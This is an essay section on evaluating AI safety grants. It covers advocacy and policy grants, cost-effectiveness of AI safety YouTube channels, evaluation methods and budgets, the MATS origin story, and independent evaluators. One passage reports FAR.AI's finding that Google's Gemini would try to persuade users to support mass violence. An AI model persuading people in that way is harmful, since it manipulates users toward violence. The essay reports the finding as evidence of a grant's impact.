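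In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Advocates might list that reversal as an outcome of their work, but the hack that preceded it is the obvious rival explanation. In November the state sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading the public and testing models without adequate safeguards. An evaluator should count the lawsuit as enforcement of SB 53 only if the state's claims rely on that law.

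New York and Illinois now have laws similar to SB 53, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An evaluator who stopped evaluating the grant when Newsom signed the bill would have missed both the gap in the law and its possible influence elsewhere.

### Public campaigns

Some advocates try to change what the public thinks. Their reach is easy to count, and Marcus Abramovitch used it to compare makers of AI safety videos. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, divided this measure by each channel's cost:

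Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

*Qa* is the importance of the audience, *Qf* is how well the video conveys its message, and *Qm* is how closely that message matches the evaluator's values. If a ten-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views, and the average viewer watches a third of it, it produces about 33 viewer-minutes per dollar. The score is about 130 with an audience weight of 4, which Abramovitch gave the channel Rational Animations, and 400 with a weight of 12, which he gave Robert Miles, an early maker of AI safety videos.

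Abramovitch estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He compared this with about 8 minutes for YouTube advertising and 10 for paying people an average global wage to watch. Part of the gap comes from the quality adjustment, which he did not apply to the other two figures.

The data are also uncertain. In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, another posting of the same article, one creator objected that his short videos should score 389 instead of 18. He said Abramovitch had counted far too few viewer-minutes and three times the true cost. Abramovitch defended including unpaid work and put the cost at $26,000, compared with the creator's $8,000. Using the creator's minutes and Abramovitch's cost gives a score of about 120. A funder could rank this creator near the bottom or the top depending on whose figures it used.

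Measuring viewer-minutes also gives the same weight to one person watching for 100 minutes as to 100 people watching for one. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, the same creator proposed counting what viewers do. A video that urged people to email their representatives led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. He believes that another video, with 1.4 million views, led to far fewer emails.

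Emails are closer to policy than views are, but still far from it. If 2,000 emails reach 400 offices, each gets five. Legislators may also learn to ignore them, as they did with phone calls.

A survey experiment can show whether a video changes opinions. The evaluator randomly assigns people to watch the video or something unrelated, then asks for their views immediately and again a month later. Detecting a rise in support for a policy from 40% to 45% takes about 1,500 people in each group. If the effect is 5 percentage points at first and 1 point after a month, a $20,000 video that reaches 100,000 people like those in the experiment would produce about 1,000 additional supporters a month later, at $20 each. People who choose to watch the video online may already agree with it, which would make the real effect smaller.

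Even broad public support may not decide a policy. Opponents of SB 1047 published a poll with loaded wording, so supporters worked with the other side on a fairer version. Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Newsom still vetoed it. A public campaign's theory of change therefore needs to include which officials would respond to public opinion and why.

### A funder's case for policy work

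Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains five grants worth about $1.16 million in total. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues that regulators have gained powers over AI faster than the ability to use them. Three grants therefore pay for better tests and clearer results. The other two are meant to protect and coordinate the organisations that would use these tests and results.

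The largest grant, $500,000 to FAR.AI, has the best evidence behind it because a specific change soon followed FAR.AI's work. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to support mass violence. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own tests and cut how often the model complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. An evaluator would still ask Google whether it had already planned this work, and check whether Gemini also improved on topics that FAR.AI hadn't tested.

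FAR.AI and Apart Research were to prepare tests of manipulation for the EU's AI Office before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. That date has passed, so Founders Pledge can now ask the office which tests it used and what it would have used otherwise.

The $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is harder to judge. It pays for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, including the AI Security Institute. Founders Pledge cites the think tank's coverage in major newspapers as evidence of its ability, but coverage measures attention. Suppose the institute had an 80% chance of surviving without the grant and an 85% chance with it. If it survived, there would be only about a 6% chance that the grant made the difference. Founders Pledge also says that rebuilding the institutions would cost far more than defending them. It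 can therefore treat survival as success and closure as proof that the threat was real, so neither result would count against the grant.

Future Matters, a German nonprofit, received $301,600 to coordinate how about 130 organisations respond to events. Founders Pledge argues that separate responses waste effort and send contradictory messages. That may be right, but Teles and Schmitt think it is sometimes better to let groups try different strategies, because nobody knows in advance which will work. Founders Pledge could check whether the groups respond faster to the next major model release than they did to the last one, and ask officials whether the joint message was more useful.

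Founders Pledge gives no probabilities for any of the five grants and doesn't say what result would lead it to stop. It also doesn't estimate whether other funders would have paid or consider whether stronger regulation could backfire. Open Philanthropy worried in its older post that tighter rules in America and Europe might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards.

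## Choosing methods for a portfolio and deciding who evaluates

Founders Pledge could follow up its five grants one by one, but a funder with 40 can't study each one closely. It has to decide which grants to examine, which method to use for each, and whether its own staff or outsiders should do the work.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares near-miss studies with the three qualitative methods. Published costs are hard to find, so the costs here are planning estimates that assume $1,000 per day of an evaluator's time.

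| | Near-miss comparison | Contribution analysis | Process tracing | Outcome harvesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much difference does getting a place make? | Did a programme help, and which steps worked? | Did a grant help to cause one known outcome? | What changed, and did the grantees contribute? |
| What must exist first | Application scores, and hundreds of applicants near the cutoff | A theory of change, and records for each link | A specific outcome, and access to documents or witnesses | Grantees' reports, and some of their time |
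| Time | About 18 months for careers to develop, then a few months' work | 6 to 18 months in Itad's five evaluations | Seldom stated; Oxfam's reviews covered up to three outcomes each | GPPAC's first review took twice as long as planned |
| Planning cost | $60,000 for five fellowships together | $70,000 per programme | $25,000 per outcome | $90,000 for 40 grants |
| Result | A difference in percentage points, with a margin of error | An account of how the programme helped | A probability that one claim is true | A partly checked list of changes |
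| Usual failure | Too few people to detect the effect | The evaluator confirms the story they started with | Good evidence about a case chosen because it succeeded | Grantees leave out failures and harms |

White and Phillips (2012), in *Addressing attribution of cause and effect in small n impact evaluations*, reviewed contribution analysis, process tracing and several similar qualitative methods. They found that many share the same core, in which evaluators set out a theory of change and its rivals, then collect evidence for and against each. The choice between them is therefore mostly about how much to cover.

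A funder can work through the options in this order:

1. Name the decision that the result could change. If there isn't one, don't pay for a study.
2. If a programme turned away enough people near its cutoff, compare them with those it narrowly accepted.
3. If nobody knows what a group of grants has changed, harvest outcomes.
4. If one claimed outcome could decide a renewal, trace it.
5. If the funder wants to improve a programme that works through several steps, use contribution analysis on the weakest ones.
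6. If none of these fits, ask the grantee to keep dated records and look again in a year.

A statistical comparison can be impossible even when a programme reaches many people. White and Phillips describe a nutrition project in Bangladesh that counselled couples in one sub-district and only women in five others. The evaluators couldn't separate the effect of counselling couples from other differences between that sub-district and the rest, however many households they surveyed. A funder who trained 300 officials in one country and none in a neighbouring country would have the same problem.

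### Forty grants and $400,000

A hypothetical funder made 40 AI safety grants worth $20 million in 2027. They went to 20 research projects ($8 million), 10 advocacy groups ($3 million), five fellowships ($5 million) and five other field-building programmes ($4 million). The funder will decide in early 2030 which to renew, and has $400,000 for evaluation. If it gives away another $20 million in the next round, the evaluation will pay for itself by making that money 2% more effective.

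| Part of the evaluation | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest outcomes from all 40 grants, and check 30 of the outcomes with outsiders | 90 | $90,000 |
| Trace the three largest claims | 75 | $75,000 |
| Compare fellows with near-misses, pooling the five fellowships | 60 | $60,000 |
| Test the theory of change of one $2 million field-building programme | 70 | $70,000 |
| Examine eight other grants, chosen at random | 48 | $48,000 |
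| Pay an outside reviewer, and pay grantees for their time | | $27,000 |
| Keep a reserve for surprises, such as a report of serious harm | | $30,000 |
| **Total** | **343** | **$400,000** |

The harvest comes first because it shows which claims are largest. Before it begins, the evaluators put all 40 grants in random order. They later select the first eight that no other part of the evaluation covers, so nobody can steer the random sample towards a favourite.

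The near-miss comparison covers two intakes of each fellowship, with 180 people just above the cutoffs and 180 just below. Looking up each person takes an hour, so the lookups take 45 working days and leave 15 for permissions and analysis. A simple comparison of groups this size could detect a rise in the share of people with AI safety jobs from 50% to 65%, but would probably miss a rise to 55%.

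Even after spending $400,000, the funder will know much less than it would like. The pooled comparison gives an average effect and can't show which fellowship is best. The closer studies cover three traced claims, five fellowships and one field-building programme. If the three claims belong to three other grants, 31 grants remain, and the evaluators examine a sample of 8. If 2 of those 8 had an important result that the harvest missed, the best estimate is that about 8 of the 31 did, but the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 18. If two of the 31 did serious harm that nobody reported, the evaluators would have a 54% chance of sampling neither.

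The evaluators also learn little about whether other funders would have paid for the same work, unless they ask those funders. They can't tell from the evaluation whether the chance of an AI catastrophe fell.

A funder with only $100,000 would probably do best to keep the near-miss comparison, which is the only part that estimates the size of an effect, and trace one large claim. Starting early also saves money. The UK government's *GCRF value for money assessment* judged a large development research fund on 14 criteria, which it based partly on evidence collected over four years. AI safety funders may not want to wait that long, but they can collect dated records and applicants' consent from the day a grant begins.

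### Why the average misleads

Suppose the evaluators find that the three largest claims are worth 60, 30 and 0 units, and that the eight grants chosen at random are worth 1 unit on average. If that average holds for all 37 grants other than those three, the portfolio is worth about 60 + 30 + 37 = 127 units, or 3.2 per grant. But a typical grant is worth 1, and two grants account for 71% of the total. Without the best grant, the average would fall to 1.7.

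Comparing averages between types of grant is even riskier. If the grant worth 60 was for research and the other 19 research grants were worth 1 each, research would average about 4 units. Advocacy grants averaging 1 would look a quarter as good, only because of one research project. Moving all the advocacy money into research would be a bet that the funder can find another project like it.

It is more useful to report separately how often grants meet their ordinary goals and what the few large successes were. For each large success, the funder can ask what anyone could have known when it made the grant.

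### The grant that helped start MATS

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger uses MATS to show how small early bets can grow. Coefficient made a $250,000 grant in 2019, when what became MATS was a side project of students linked to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. By 2026, MATS was taking around 100 people at a time and reported that more than 80% of its alumni worked full time in AI safety and security.

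The grant record suggests a less direct route. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* describes what appears to be the same grant, made in December 2019 to pay for student research and a speaker series connected with two teachers of a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". The description does not mention AI alignment or a programme for software engineers.

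More money followed before MATS began. The initiative received $1.5 million for student education in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, and $210,000 for its summer fellowships in May 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship*. The first grants Open Philanthropy describes as for MATS came to $195,000, and it later dated its earlier support for MATS to November 2021. All these grants add up to about $2.2 million. Much of that paid for other activities, so starting MATS probably cost between $250,000 and $2.2 million.

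The story does show that a modest grant to people with a short track record can lead to something important, even if the funder doesn't foresee what. An evaluator who visited in 2021 and judged the 2019 grant by its stated purpose would have counted talks and student projects and missed its main result.

But Berger chose this example because it had worked, so it can't show how often such grants work. It also doesn't show whether the students would have started MATS with other money. The same is true of Smith's account of Coefficient's early support for Redwood Research. Berger also discloses that his wife has worked at MATS since December 2025. That is a good reason to have someone else choose the examples, though it doesn't make the story less accurate.

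Listing every grant from the same year would help. Open Philanthropy's public list for 2019 includes $4.8 million for 80,000 Hours, $2.8 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $2.7 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also gave $1 million to Ought, a research nonprofit, and $200,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Together with the Stanford grant, these grants total $11.7 million, and the Stanford grant is about 2% of that.

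Most of these organisations already had staff, so a fairer comparison would be with every small first grant to a student or volunteer project. Suppose there were 20 such grants of $250,000 each, and only one led to anything like MATS. That success would have cost $5 million, not $250,000. The success could also be luck. If each of the 20 grants had a 5% chance of a success that large, a funder would have a 64% chance of getting at least one in a given year and a 36% chance of getting none. The list of grants should therefore cover several years. It should also include rejected applicants, in case some built something just as good without the money.

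Sempere (2021) has already tried this for another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) explained a round of the fund's grants, which totaled $875,150 and went to 21 grantees. Two years later, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere searched online for the results of 23 grants from that round and the one before it.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
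| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as good as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Between 48% and 74% of the grants met expectations, depending on how the six with little information turned out. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were much more successful, though a funder who had heard only the MATS story might have concluded the opposite.

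Sempere's judgements were quick and relied on public information, so it would be unwise to rank individual grants by them. But the exercise took little effort, and he was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had done it before.

### Insiders or outsiders

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. The field is so small that anyone able to judge the work probably knows some of the people who did it.

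In the debate over the audit of talent programmes, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that an outside study isn't necessarily better than a funder's own. Judging an AI safety programme takes a detailed understanding of new research and of AI strategy, and he thinks Coefficient employs most of the best people for this. His critics replied that other fields almost universally prefer outside evaluations. They added that choosing the best available grant is a different skill from measuring what a past grant changed, and that few AI safety specialists are trained in measurement.

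The two sides disagree less than it seems. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better, but doubted that anyone could hire one while funders themselves struggle to recruit. He said he would pay for such a team if MATS didn't have an obvious interest in the results.

Kidd is right that some questions need a specialist, such as whether a graduate's paper matters. But anyone careful can find out whether a rejected applicant now works in AI safety, or which candidate an employer would otherwise have hired, and these questions have the least published evidence. Coefficient's detailed studies of MATS may be excellent, but other donors can't learn from them or check them while they are private. Grantmakers also have a personal stake in whether the grants they recommended turn out well.

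*Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) shows what outside evaluators can and can't do. Townsend assessed Longview Philanthropy's public fund for Giving What We Can, a group that advises donors. The team had about ten researcher-days per organisation and spent much of that time on planning and correspondence. Longview shared its internal reasoning for several grants, with parts blacked out. Townsend could follow the argument for a technical grant, but had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

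Townsend still made some useful findings. One write-up contained nothing negative about the people proposed for funding. Longview checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant, so it could learn little from the grants it didn't renew. But Townsend couldn't tell whether Longview's fund or the Long-Term Future Fund did more good per dollar, and Giving What We Can decided to split its money equally between them. Ten days is long enough to check how a funder makes decisions but far too short to measure what its grants achieved.

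Townsend was not fully independent either. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022 and written its publicity, and both organisations belonged to the same legal entity. Giving What We Can stopped managing the publicity partway through the evaluation and disclosed all of this. Its *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* claims that nobody had independently evaluated such evaluators before Giving What We Can began.

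Outside evaluators also have biases. White and Phillips warn that evaluators can distort evidence as they gather and present it, and that the people they interview can mislead them. An evaluator hired by a funder may also want to be hired again.

An outside evaluator and the grantmakers should divide the work. The evaluator chooses the sample, does the interviews and writes the conclusions. The grantmakers supply the records, explain the context and correct factual mistakes. For questions that need expertise, specialists rate the grantees' work without knowing who funded it. If the evaluator has close ties to some grantees, a second person should assess those grants, since leaving them out creates a gap in the results. The contract should guarantee the evaluator's fee and right to publish whatever they find.

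### What to publish

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant and showed it to some of the fund's managers, but published only the totals and two examples. He thought that most grantees had taken reasonable risks, that public criticism could hurt them, and that some of his judgements might be wrong. These are good reasons to protect a person who received $30,000 to try out an idea, but much weaker ones for protecting an organisation that has received $10 million and uses its results to raise more.

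A funder could therefore publish named evaluations of its large grants to organisations, and only totals for grants to individuals. Grantees would see a draft and could correct it or add a reply, but couldn't block publication. Some material has to stay private. Policy groups may have promised officials confidentiality, and grantmakers consider many of their most impressive successes too sensitive to describe. The evaluator can still read this material and report how many claims they checked in private and how many held up.

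If funders publish favourable evaluations more often than disappointing ones, their grants will look more successful than they were. Suppose evaluators complete ten studies, four favourable and six disappointing. If funders release all four favourable studies but only two of the others, readers will see a success rate of 67% instead of 40%. With a public list of studies, made before any results arrive, readers could see that four are missing.

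Grantees have little reason to volunteer for outside evaluation. Kidd suggested that AI Safety Camp paid for an outside assessment because it had trouble raising money, while better-funded programmes didn't feel that pressure. If he is right, the programmes that publish the most evidence may be the ones that funders trust least, and a lack of published evidence doesn't imply that a programme failed. Funders could remove the problem by including the cost of an outside evaluation in every large grant. They would also have to renew funding for some grantees that honestly reported failures, or other grantees would soon learn to hide theirs.

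### A GiveWell for AI safety

Several people have proposed an independent evaluator that would publish its reasoning about AI safety groups, as GiveWell does for global health charities. In a reply to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025), Michael Dickens wrote that nobody could estimate how much a donation reduces extinction risk with anything close to GiveWell's rigour, because the inputs would be guesses and changing them would radically change the answer. He still thought more people should write down such estimates.

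Claire Zabel, who investigated the 2019 Stanford grant and used to work at GiveWell, added that AI safety changes too fast for estimates to stay useful. She contrasted it with global health, where GiveWell can rely on studies such as one that took eight years from start to publication. She also thought there were fewer small and medium-sized donors who would act on the estimates. Her second point would be weaker if many employees of AI companies began to give.

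Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, also saw social obstacles. In a close-knit field, people exchange opinions in private, and publishing criticism takes a thick skin. Large funders have little to gain from releasing their analyses, because they will have money to give either way. By April 2026, Manifund had published only its comparison of AI safety video makers and had nothing else planned.

An outsider can't easily fill the gap alone. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes a 20-hour search for good places to donate. The search narrowed more than 50 organisations to 13 nonprofits working on how to make superintelligent AI safe. Six of these were openly seeking donations, but there was too little evidence to rank them. One difficulty was that outsiders couldn't tell whether Open Philanthropy had rejected a group or the group had never applied.

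An independent evaluator could still help donors a lot without producing a single ranking. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda suggested estimating what a grant would achieve under stated assumptions. For example, suppose a grant for testing models is worth 10 if very powerful AI arrives by 2030 and 2 if it arrives later, while a grant for PhD students is worth 1 in the first case and 12 in the second. A donor who thinks an early arrival is 70% likely would value the grants at 7.6 and 4.3, and should choose testing. At 50%, the values are 6 and 6.5, so the PhD grant is slightly better. The evaluator can supply the four estimates and let donors use their own probabilities.

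Such an evaluator would also have to commission basic studies, since GiveWell relies heavily on research by others and AI safety has very little such research. Funding the evaluator would be a problem because Coefficient supplies so much of the field's money. Several funders could pay into a common pool for five years at a time, with no say over which grants the evaluator studies.

The closest thing so far is a public database of projects and reviews. Brooks (2026) announced it in April in *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, describing it as a mix of a business directory and GiveWell, mainly for donors with $100,000 to $10 million or more to give. He acknowledged that public criticism could hurt people and that projects might try to game the reviews. He also said that anyone can opt out, so the database may lack organisations that expect bad reviews.

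A first round of grants, worth $1 million, opened in July. Reviewers could see one another's scores, and a commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) worried that they would follow the crowd. If four people endorse a project after reading an enthusiastic first review, their votes may add little information. Brooks has considered hiding the scores in later rounds.

Reviewers judge proposals, not results, so their reviews can't yet show which grants worked. With grants of $5,000 to $50,000, the round could fund between 20 and 200 projects. Brooks promised to make all applications, reviews and decisions public, so in 2028 anyone could look up what happened to the funded projects and to those that narrowly missed out, without a funder's private files.
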